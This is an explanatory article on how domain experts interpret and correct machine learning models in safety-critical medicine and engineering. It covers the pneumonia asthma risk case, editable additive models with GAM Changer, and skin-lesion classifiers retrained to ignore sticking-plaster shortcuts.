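# Domain experts as interpreters of machine learning outputs where safety is at stake

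## What it means for an expert to interpret a model's output

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Hospitals, child protection agencies, offshore engineers and aircraft designers use such programs, or are trying them out, in work where a wrong answer can injure someone. Many of the people who build, buy and regulate these programs hold that a domain expert must interpret their outputs. A domain expert, such as a radiologist or a geotechnical engineer, is skilled in the field where the program is used, not in machine learning. To interpret an output is to judge what it means in the case at hand and whether to act on it. Moharir (2025), in *Spotlight on AI*, gives a typical version of this view: in aviation, models monitor sensor data for early signs of equipment failure, and engineers confirm the findings before anyone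 acts.

When a patient arrives in an emergency room with bleeding in the stomach or gut, a physician has to decide whether to admit him. The Glasgow-Blatchford score combines nine facts about him into one number. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) notes that international guidelines suggest patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score is far simpler than most learned models, but with either, the physician has a number that may leave out something she can see in the patient.

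We can test whether an expert adds anything to a model's score. If two patients have the same score, and physicians tend to admit the one who turns out to need treatment, they must be using information from outside the score. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) examined 2,893 bleeding patients at one large academic hospital system and found suggestive evidence that physicians do this. The caution is warranted because records of who received treatment are an imperfect guide to who needed it, since patients whom physicians admit are also more likely to receive it.

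### Where experts act

The physician in this example judges a single output from a model already in use. Experts can also contribute before or during training, when they label examples, choose which measurements to include, write down rules or correct the algorithm as it learns. They can also inspect a finished model as a whole, before anyone uses it with patients, to check whether its patterns make sense. Doctors who inspected a pneumonia model this way found that asthma lowered its estimate of a patient's risk.

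That kind of inspection requires a glass-box model, one whose complete calculation a person can examine. For an opaque model, the best available substitute is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction to account for it. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) consider this substitute weaker for safety because the explanation is not the rule that produced the prediction. An expert could approve the explanation and still know little about the rule.

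Much research on people and learning systems concerns training. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into work on data processing, intervention in model training, and the design of whole systems. It describes the field's aim as an accurate model at minimum cost. Keeping a bad output from reaching a patient is a different aim, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

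### Why a low average error can hide a dangerous one

In supervised learning an algorithm starts from $m$ labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_m, y_m)$. Here $x$ might be the measurements taken from a patient and $y$ what happened to that patient. The algorithm searches a family of functions for the function $h$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(x_i), y_i\big),$$

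where $L$ measures how far a prediction lies from the truth, for instance as a squared difference. Developers then compute the same sort of average on test data, which they held back from training, and that is usually the figure they report.

A model can have high average accuracy and still make every error that matters. According to *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, about 2% of patients admitted to US hospitals die during their stay. A program that predicts survival for every patient would therefore be right about 98% of the time but miss every death.

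A program that predicts survival for every patient is too crude to fool anyone, and a better measure, AUC, shows that it does no better than chance. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect model scores 1, and chance is 0.5, which is what this program scores. But AUC is an average over all such pairs of patients, so a model can rank most pairs well and still fail on a small group in which failure does the most harm.

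In medical imaging, a model may do well only on the common kinds of case within a label, a problem researchers call hidden stratification. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The study used three methods to find these subsets: experts can label the subtypes before testing, a person can look for patterns in the errors, or an algorithm can group similar cases and compare error rates between groups. The first two depend on someone who knows which subsets would be clinically important.

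The problem is still open seven years later. Developers commonly sort test cases by recorded attributes and look for a group with many errors, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which a model fails do not always match anything in the records. Some of these failures come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no valid connection with it in use, such as an image artefact peculiar to one hospital. Developers can also search automatically for clusters of errors inside a network, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) observes that training pushes a network to disregard nuisance variation between images. The traces that such a search needs may therefore be faint.

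*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity passes some threshold, so a missed diagnosis counts but a badly compressed video does not. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty exists when the probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain.

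Minimising average loss addresses only risk. It assumes that the training examples come from the same population as the cases the model will be used on, which may be false in ways nobody can check. Even when the assumption holds, some regions of the input space may contain few examples, and in those regions $h$ reflects the assumptions built into the algorithm rather than evidence. The number of cases the model is used on also matters. A web portal can average over billions of clicks, but a diagnostic model used on a handful of patients may by chance get several hard cases, and Varshney argues that its maximum error then matters more than its average error. Finally, $L$ measures only the distance between numbers, so it does not account for loss of life.

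This account gives the expert a definite job. Some models have a reject option, which means that when confidence is low, the system returns no prediction and a person examines the case. Designers usually measure confidence by a case's distance from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. In a region without training examples, that distance is a poor measure of confidence, and the model can be wrong about a case far from the boundary. Varshney therefore proposes sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a person can step in only when there is time. A system that must act within milliseconds can fail safely only by stopping automatically.

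Neither paper tests whether an expert who takes over does better than the algorithm. The expert may not, because experts have also seen few patients with a rare combination of features. The proposal depends on experts doing more with a few cases than an algorithm can.

### Holzinger's argument for experts inside the learning process

*Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (Holzinger, 2016) centrally claims that people can help algorithms learn. Holzinger observed that most of his field wanted to take people out of learning altogether, and argued that medicine was a poor place to try it. Many medical data sets are small, and some conditions are rare, such as CADASIL, an inherited cause of stroke that affects about 5 people in 100,000. Doctors also often diagnose reliably without being able to state the rules they follow, so an engineer cannot simply interview them and program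 the answers. Holzinger hoped that an algorithm could learn such knowledge from a doctor's repeated interventions.

Holzinger set out four machine learning pipelines, which differ in the person's role. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data and the expert checks the result at the end. In supervised learning, people supply the labels, and perhaps choose the features, before the algorithm starts. Semi-supervised learning mixes labelled and unlabelled data and uses similarity to extend the labels to the unlabelled data. In interactive machine learning, a person repeatedly corrects or steers the algorithm during training. One system he describes sorts data into clusters and shows them to a user, who can ask it to split one cluster or merge two. The algorithm makes that local change and shows the result again, repeating the process until the user is satisfied.

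Holzinger wrote that there was little quantitative evidence that interactive learning worked, and practically none on how the interaction improves an algorithm. He suggested that automatic methods dominated partly because they are easier to evaluate and so quicker to publish. Experiments that involve a doctor are harder to replicate, because another laboratory can copy the data and code but can't use the same doctor. This is a serious problem where safety is at stake, because a method that depends on one person's judgement may change when that person leaves.

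Holzinger's group then ran experiments on a puzzle rather than on patients. The puzzle was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. In ant colony optimisation, a standard way to find good approximate answers, simulated ants build many tours, the links in good tours gain weight, and later ants favour heavier links. *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (Holzinger, Plass and colleagues, 2017) describes how a person could intervene in this process. For example, the person might set a 50% chance that any ant at point B goes next to point C. The rest of the time, the ant follows its usual rule, with C excluded.

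Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive machine learning*, tested a version of the idea with a computer game. Twenty-six students played 95 games in which they steered a snake between apples, and the weight of each link they travelled was multiplied by five. The players did not realise they were guiding an algorithm. The researchers also ran the algorithm alone for every game. The average tour was roughly 1% to 2.5% shorter with human guidance on all three maps, and the differences were statistically significant. The guided algorithm also beat the students' own routes.

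The result is real but small, and it depended on tuning. Doubling the weights had no significant effect, and factors above five made the algorithm perform worse because players' mistakes then had too much influence. The players had no special expertise, the task involved no prediction, and bad routes harmed no one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can usefully guide a search, but it does not test Holzinger's larger claim from 2016 about doctors and rare diseases.

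### Who controls the decision

Holzinger's doctor in the loop improves an algorithm, while the emergency physician makes a decision about a patient. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that using the same name for both arrangements leads researchers to measure the wrong thing.

Natarajan and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop from AI in the loop by who controls the decision. A video service that takes users' corrections into account and then chooses what to show has a human in its loop. An example of AI in the loop is a program that warns a physician who has prescribed oral steroids to a diabetic patient with an injured knee that diabetes is a reason to reconsider. The physician may decide that relieving the acute pain comes first, or she may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. She treated patients before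 the program arrived and could go on without it.

The difference affects evaluation most. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of the video service, but it matters little for the steroid warning, which should be judged by whether patients do better when the physician has the program than when she does not. That depends on how she reads its warnings. Natarajan and colleagues also accept that one arrangement can sit inside the other. Checking for drug interactions is a well-defined task that a machine can lead, but it is part of general diagnosis, which is not well defined and which a person should lead.

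The paper presents an argument without experiments, and its distinction is clearer in theory than in clinical practice. A physician who accepts every suggestion controls the decision only in name. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, can lead her to do this without anyone having planned it.

Liu and Shen, in *Human-centric Machine Learning*, would design learning systems around the people who use them and are affected by them. They warn against treating people as fallbacks for imperfect models, and say that people don't find it easy to sanity-check an automated system's decisions. This conflicts with Varshney's reject option, which uses people as a fallback. The disagreement is factual and concerns how well people judge when a system refers only occasional cases to them.

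### Three reasons for requiring an expert

People who say an expert must interpret the output may have any of three reasons in mind, and different evidence would support or refute each one.

One reason to have an expert interpret a model's output is that the data omit something the expert knows. The triage study tested for this, and other studies can do the same, by checking whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome once the model's output is taken into account. If physicians were drawing on a fact that someone could record, a later model may include it, and the case for relying on their reading would then be weaker.

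Another is that no complete specification exists of what makes an output right or wrong. More data will not fix this. The steroid decision involves a trade-off between pain and blood sugar, and records of past prescriptions cannot settle how much risk is acceptable to relieve a given amount of pain. Varshney makes a similar point about loans, where the applicant, the lender and society would each write a different loss function. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that systems controlling physical machinery have so many possible outcomes that listing them all is nearly impossible, let alone assigning a loss to each. In these cases, the expert supplies part of the standard for judging the output. Agreement among experts then matters a good deal, because without it the standard applied to a patient depends on which expert is on duty.

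The remaining reason to require an expert is that someone must answer for the decision. It can hold even when the expert does not improve accuracy, because a patient harmed by a treatment may be owed an account from a person who could have chosen otherwise. Studies of accuracy can neither establish nor refute this. They also cannot show whether the expert had the time, information and authority to refuse, but her working conditions can. If she had none of these, the requirement gives the patient someone to blame but does not protect them.

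Moharir's engineers, who confirm a sensor warning before anyone acts on it, might be there for any of the three reasons, and the reason determines what counts as success. If an expert's job is to fill gaps in the data, she has failed when she makes the model's predictions slightly worse, but she may still be doing her job if she is there to answer for the result.

### Verification and validation

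Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements and the system suit real-world use.

Suppose a hospital requires a model that triages bleeding patients to flag at least 99 of every 100 in its test records who needed treatment. A programmer with no medical training can verify the model by running it and counting the patients it flags correctly. Validating it requires asking whether those records resemble the patients who now arrive and whether one miss in a hundred is tolerable for this kind of bleeding. The model would pass verification but be useless if its flags appeared after the physician had already decided. People who know the emergency room have to answer questions like these, which make up more of the work when the written specification covers less of what matters. For systems that could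 injure someone, engineers may combine the evidence from verification and validation in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

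## The pneumonia risk model that doctors could read and correct

The pneumonia model in which asthma lowered a patient's estimated risk dates from a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely recover at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much per patient as home care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). But if a model underestimated a patient's risk, that patient might be sent home and die.

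Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. Clinicians chose 46 of the more than 250 items in the database, such as age, breathing rate and blood test results, because they knew or suspected that these were linked with death. The team trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, counting the deaths among those with the lowest predicted risk. In the lowest-risk 30%, fewer than 1.5% had died, whichever model made the predictions.

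The neural networks were among the most accurate models, but their lead on these records was small. The team estimated that showing a reliable difference between any of the other models and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, would take at least 27,000 test patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana, Yin Lou and colleagues, put the networks' advantage over logistic regression at about 0.02 in AUC on these records. The advantage was much larger on another of the project's datasets, where the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Caruana had worked on the original project, and he and his colleagues recall that its members nonetheless judged the networks too risky for patients and used logistic regression.

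The reason came from a less accurate method. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that learned rules a person could read. One rule classed patients as low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Another gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general.

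The asthma rule appears in neither of the 1990s papers, so the story depends on what Caruana and colleagues wrote two decades later. But they trained a new model on the same 14,199 records and found the pattern again.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Caruana and colleagues attribute the rule to the treatment these patients received. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The association between asthma and survival was real in the records, but it would hold only as long as doctors kept treating these patients as urgent cases. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send them home without the care that had kept them alive.

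A model trained on these records estimates, for a patient with findings $x$,

$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{the care doctors chose}),$$

while an admission decision depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{sent home}).$$

The risk of dying with hospital care and the risk without it may be similar for a young patient with mild pneumonia, but they could differ greatly for a patient with asthma. The database could not show this difference because it covered only patients who had been admitted to hospital.

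The project's members knew about this weakness in general terms. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that using their models for admissions required assuming that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The best test would be to randomly assign patients to hospital or home, but they considered that unethical because it would send some severely ill patients home. The readable rule identified a particular kind of patient for whom the assumption was probably false.

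Asthma is not a shortcut, because it has a strong connection with the danger of pneumonia. The model had the direction wrong.

The team could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. But they worried that nobody could inspect the network for similar patterns. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one would have known. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single number that the team could change.

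### A model that doctors can read as graphs

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a glass-box model that could compete with opaque ones on accuracy. It is called a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, and its equation is

$$g\big(E[y]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so $E[y]$ is the probability of death, $p$. The link function $g$ converts that probability into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that separate contributions can be added. The constant $\beta_0$ is the same for every patient. Each shape function $f_j$ gives the amount by which one finding, such as age, raises or lowers the log-odds. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for two findings taken together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line and there are no $f_{ij}$ terms.

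A doctor can read each $f_j$ as a graph, with the finding along the bottom and its contribution to risk up the side. The pairs appear as coloured maps. The map for age and cancer shows why the model needs pairs. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, probably because some of them have had cancer since childhood.

The algorithm fits the single-finding graphs first, using many small decision trees. It then looks for pairs of findings that account for what those graphs leave unexplained. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the pneumonia model consists of 56 graphs and maps. Finally, it shifts each graph and map up or down until its average contribution across the training patients is zero, and adjusts $\beta_0$ to match. A person can then delete a graph without changing the average risk score.

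The division of an effect between a graph and a map is partly arbitrary. Adding a curve to the age graph and subtracting the same curve from the map of age and cancer would leave every prediction unchanged. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, calls it cheating to make an edit by moving an effect elsewhere in this way. His algorithm puts as much as it can into the single-finding graphs, but a doctor who checks only the age graph still doesn't see every way the model uses age.

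Caruana and colleagues tested the method on the pneumonia records, with the same split into training and test patients as in 1997. They also used it on a much larger set of hospital records to predict which patients would return within 30 days of going home. They compared it with random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine so many decision trees that nobody can follow the result.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
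|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On pneumonia, the additive model with pairwise interactions correctly ranks about 1.4 more pairs of patients in every hundred than logistic regression does. The table doesn't include a neural network, but if the 1990s networks correctly ranked about two more pairs per hundred than logistic regression on these records, they were roughly level with the new model.

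Some of the gain came from not using ranges that experts had chosen. For the 1990s study, clinicians had divided each measurement into ranges they considered medically meaningful, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues trained the new model on those ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the estimated risk, perhaps because these patients, like those with asthma, receive early and aggressive care. The 1990s team missed both patterns, although they had readable models. The heart rate graph exposed a problem in the records. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database entered a zero for both normal and missing rates, and 91% of patients had a zero.

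A doctor could look through the pneumonia model's 56 graphs in an afternoon. The model that predicts returns to hospital has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues examined individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each added to that patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the six largest terms were all for drugs, most of which treat cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. A doctor can infer from the doses that the cancer may not be responding to treatment, which the model does not represent.

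Sorting terms by their contribution to one patient's prediction helps someone judge that prediction. It is less useful for finding an error that affects only a small group, because the term responsible may matter little to the model as a whole. Caruana and colleagues suggest ranking terms partly by the largest contribution each can make for any patient, which should move some of the terms with these errors nearer the top.

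### What an edit does to a patient's risk

In the pneumonia records, 10.86% of patients died. Take an invented patient whose other findings cancel out, so that his risk without the asthma term is exactly this average. His log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{0.1086}{0.8914} \approx -2.105.$$

Suppose the model's asthma term is $-0.3$. His log-odds become $-2.405$, and converting back gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.405}} \approx 0.083,$$

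or about 8.3%. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, his risk returns to 10.9%. If she redraws it as $+0.3$, his risk is about 14.1%. A hospital that sent home everyone with a risk below 10% would send this man home under the original model and admit him under either edited one.

The doctor can't determine from the records which edit to choose. Deleting the term would mean assuming that asthma is irrelevant, which she has good reason to think is false. A term of $+0.3$ has the right direction, but the database contains no evidence for that number over 0.1 or 0.8.

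The right number also depends on why the patients with asthma survived. An interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal includes a second explanation, that people with asthma seek care for pneumonia as soon as they notice symptoms. These patients would probably still come early after a hospital adopted the model, so this part of their lower risk would remain. The part due to intensive care would disappear if the hospital stopped providing that care. Caruana and colleagues do not report how much each contributed.

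Caruana advises against leaving asthma out before training, because doing so hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. The model could still learn part of asthma's effect through findings that tend to accompany it, such as wheezing, and a doctor would have no asthma graph in which to notice this.

### GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program that lets a doctor edit a graph in a web browser. Previously, this required someone who could write code. The doctor selects a section of the graph and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with a neighbouring point or set it to zero. She can also make the section rise or fall steadily, in which case the program finds the closest such curve to the original, giving more weight to values that many patients have.

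The program recalculates the model's accuracy after every edit, for all patients in a sample, for those the edit affects, or for a group such as women. It also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. A doctor can undo any change and record her reasons for it, and she must review all her edits before saving the model.

A physician on the research team trained a model to predict which children a hospital would treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then edited it with GAM Changer. The data covered 26,564 children, and the model's AUC was 0.865. Because the model predicted whether a child had been treated, a delay in treatment could make a sick child look safe. The estimated risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F (39.4 to 40°C), and the physician suspected that doctors may have been waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down.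 The physician levelled the dip, and also removed a peak at 96°F (35.6°C) because there was no medical reason for that temperature to be more dangerous than 95°F.

The graph for breathing rate needed more care. Risk rose unevenly with faster breathing and stayed flat between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal for the child's age. A straight line would have removed both the unevenness and the flat stretch. The team wanted to keep the flat stretch because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at these rates without needing treatment for sepsis, so they used the rising curve, which preserved it.

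The team had little evidence about very low blood pressure. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had a reading more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The original model gave these children a lower risk estimate than children with slightly higher readings. The physician raised the estimate, preferring some false alarms to a missed case of sepsis.

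The team also edited the pneumonia model from 2015. They deleted the effect of asthma, which they called a conservative choice because asthma might well warrant a term that raises the predicted risk. They smoothed a jump at age 87, where the predicted chance of death had risen by 4.89 percentage points in one year. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been similar to that of people 30 years younger. This last change lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and, among the 28 patients it affected, added two wrong predictions of death.

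These examples show that a physician can use the program while on a video call with its developers. In the formal user study, seven data scientists, rather than physicians, edited a model of loan repayment. All seven already used additive models at work. They found the program easy to use and rated it 7 out of 7 for enjoyment. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the participants' edits improved the model.

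The participants disagreed about what to change. One suggested task was to raise the scores of applicants with very little debt relative to their income. Five of the seven thought the original low scores made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, a third left them as they were, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. If doctors disagreed as much about sepsis, a child's estimated risk would depend partly on who had edited the model.

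### Does every model need an expert editor?

Caruana's 2017 talk describes a model trained on a million patients and thousands of good clinical measurements, with an AUC of 0.95. He says a human expert must be able to understand and edit the model before a hospital can safely use it.

The asthma case supports his view that a high test score is not enough. Patients with asthma in both the training and test groups had benefited from the same intensive care, so rating them low risk made a model more accurate on the test.

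A correct edit can therefore lower the measured accuracy. Suppose 8% of the test patients with asthma died. A model that predicts an average risk of 14% for them will look less accurate than one that predicts 8%, even if 14% is closer to the true risk for patients who go home. A mistaken edit can lower accuracy by just as much, so a doctor cannot use the score to check whether she was right. Wang and colleagues use the score mainly to catch accidental damage.

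Better evidence would have to come from patients whose care the model influences. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the model to some clinicians at random and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there. A trial comparing an edited model with the original would test Caruana's claim most directly, but neither his 2015 paper nor the GAM Changer paper includes one.

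Experts may also delete patterns that are true. The model might predict a lower risk for patients over 100 because of a few faulty records, or because people who live that long are unusually resilient. Wang and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities but raised the predicted risk anyway, because they feared depriving old people of care. One of the data scientists in their study worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues warn that their safeguards cannot stop a user from introducing bias or manipulating predictions on purpose.

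A surprising graph is worth investigating, but surprise alone is a weak reason to edit the model. The asthma pattern was surprising, yet it was true of the records. It was dangerous because it would stop being true once a hospital acted on it. Recognising this requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma, so a domain expert is better placed than a data scientist to find such problems. She can still be wrong about the disease, so where suitable data exist it makes sense to test her belief before editing the model, as engineers did with their beliefs about burying subsea cables.

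Even a cautious edit can harm patients. Most of the edits to the sepsis and pneumonia models raised the predicted risk, which leads to more treatment and more admissions. Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous places, and that low-risk patients are safer at home. Wang and colleagues would favour lower risk predictions in prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms much riskier than missed cases. An edit thus combines a belief about the disease with a judgement about which mistake is worse, and the right judgement depends on what the model is for. Caruana notes that the unedited pneumonia model would be good for a health insurer. An insurer may only want to know how many patients will die under existing care.

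In 2005, Cooper, Caruana and colleagues drew a very different lesson from the same project. They found that a neural network best predicted death and other severe outcomes in a second group of pneumonia patients. They concluded that researchers should seek the most accurate model possible, because even small gains in accuracy could improve care for such a common disease. The two lessons conflict only when the most accurate model is opaque. For the pneumonia records in the 2015 study, a hospital could have used a readable model without losing accuracy, so Caruana's case for choosing it there is strong.

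His later claims go further than his evidence. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, he says that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is an impression from decades of experience, and he gives no count to support it. He also says that many end users never want to look at the model and would rather see a red, yellow or green signal. Clinicians who see only that signal depend on edits that someone else made and that they may never examine.

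The pneumonia case justifies a narrower requirement than Caruana's. Before a hospital uses a model, someone who understands how patients got into the data and how doctors treated them should check what the model learned. One way to fix any problems they find is to edit the graphs by hand, but better data or a different model may sometimes be safer, particularly when nobody knows what the corrected graph should look like.

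Caruana's method also works only when the inputs mean something to a doctor. He accepts that deep neural networks do better on images, where each input may be the brightness of a single pixel. A dermatologist has no view on how one pixel should affect the risk of cancer, so experts who want to correct an image model may have to retrain it.

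## Skin-lesion classifiers retrained on experts' corrections

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public set of skin photographs that researchers use to train programs to recognise cancer. About half of the images of benign lesions show a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, but none of the images of malignant lesions do. A neural network can therefore get many benign cases right by detecting the patch. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues found that an ordinary network learned to do this.

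The patch is a shortcut, because a patch beside a mole does not make the mole harmless. If a doctor photographed a melanoma next to a patch, the network might call it benign. A standard test would not reveal this error, because the test images come from the same collection, in which no malignant lesion has a patch. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar case, in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

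Doctors could correct the pneumonia model by redrawing a graph. An image network has no graph for "patch" to redraw, so a dermatologist can instead specify during training which parts of an image the network should ignore.

### How a correction enters training

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) introduced explanatory interactive learning, which puts the expert in a loop with the algorithm. The algorithm selects an image and the network predicts its label. The expert then checks the prediction and a post hoc explanation of it, often a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction.

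If the prediction and explanation both look right, the expert does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she gives the correct label, as in older forms of interactive learning. The new case is a correct prediction with a wrong explanation. For example, if the network predicts "benign" but the explanation highlights the plaster, she marks the plaster as irrelevant. The algorithm retrains the network with her correction and selects another image, repeating this until the network is good enough or her allotted time runs out.

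An expert's mark can be used to make copies of the image that keep the label but have random contents in the marked region, which makes that region less useful for predicting the label. Schramowski and colleagues tried this on small pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A program stood in for the expert and marked every square correctly.

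### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Her mark can also change what the network minimises. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on marked inputs:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\ln \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad s_n = \sum_k \ln \hat{y}_{nk}$$

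Here $n$ indexes the training images, $k$ the possible labels, and $d$ an image's inputs, such as the brightness of its pixels. The value of input $d$ in image $n$ is $x_{nd}$. The indicator $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct label for image $n$ and 0 otherwise. The network gives label $k$ a probability of $\hat{y}_{nk}$ for image $n$, and $s_n$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all labels. Each $\theta_i$ is one of the network's adjustable weights. The expert supplies $A$, setting $A_{nd}$ to 1 if input $d$ should not matter in image $n$ and leaving it at 0 otherwise.

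The first part is the usual loss, which is low when the network gives the correct labels high probabilities. The second part is the penalty, which contains a derivative that measures how quickly the logarithms of the probabilities change when one input changes slightly. Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally, and multiplying by $A_{nd}$ removes every input the expert did not mark. The third part keeps the weights small, a standard way to reduce overfitting. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and third parts. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two parts have similar orders of magnitude.

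In an invented example with two inputs, $x_1$ is $-1$ for a lesion with a smooth border and $1$ for one with an irregular border, and $x_2$ is $1$ if the image contains a patch and $0$ if not. One training image shows a benign lesion with a smooth border and a patch, so $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=1$. A "patch model" calculates the log-odds of cancer as $-2x_2$, and a "border model" calculates them as $2x_1$. Both give $-2$ for this image, which is a 12% probability of cancer, so the first part of the loss is $-\ln 0.881 \approx 0.127$ for both. The third part is also the same, since each model has one weight of size 2.

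The expert now marks the patch, which sets $A$ to 0 for the border and 1 for the patch. In a model this simple, with probability $p$ of cancer and weight $w_d$ on input $d$, the derivative in the penalty works out to

$$(1-2p)\,w_d .$$

For the patch model this is $(1-0.238)\times(-2)\approx-1.52$, and its square is 2.32. It is zero for the border model, which gives the patch no weight. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1, the first two parts add up to 0.359 for the patch model and 0.127 for the border model, so training favours the border model. For a patient with an irregular melanoma next to a plaster, the patch model gives a 12% probability of cancer and the border model gives 88%.

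In this two-label case, the penalty is zero when $p$ is 0.5, because $(1-2p)$ is zero. The network can therefore use the patch without penalty on an image where it gives both labels equal probability. At other values of $p$, the penalty discourages the network from using marked inputs but does not prevent it. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting those inputs, because an expert's marks may be imprecise.

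### What happened when researchers penalised the patches

Rieger and colleagues trained and tested networks on 21,654 ISIC images whose diagnosis was certain, 2,282 of which showed malignant lesions. They used their own penalty, based on contextual decomposition, which splits the network's output into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part that comes from everything else. The penalty grows as the part from the patch moves away from zero.

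| Training method | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary training, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Penalty from Rieger and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty helped slightly. On images without patches, the network correctly ranked about two more pairs of lesions in every hundred than it did after ordinary training. Leaving the patched images out of training achieved half of that gain without any explanations. The older penalty made the network much worse, but it didn't get a fair trial, because limited computer memory forced Rieger and colleagues to train on small batches of images and kept them from trying a wide range of settings.

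Neither set of test images included a malignant lesion with a patch, because the collection has none. The experiment therefore did not measure the shortcut's dangerous error, which is classifying a malignant lesion as benign because a patch is present. Pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions would test this more directly.

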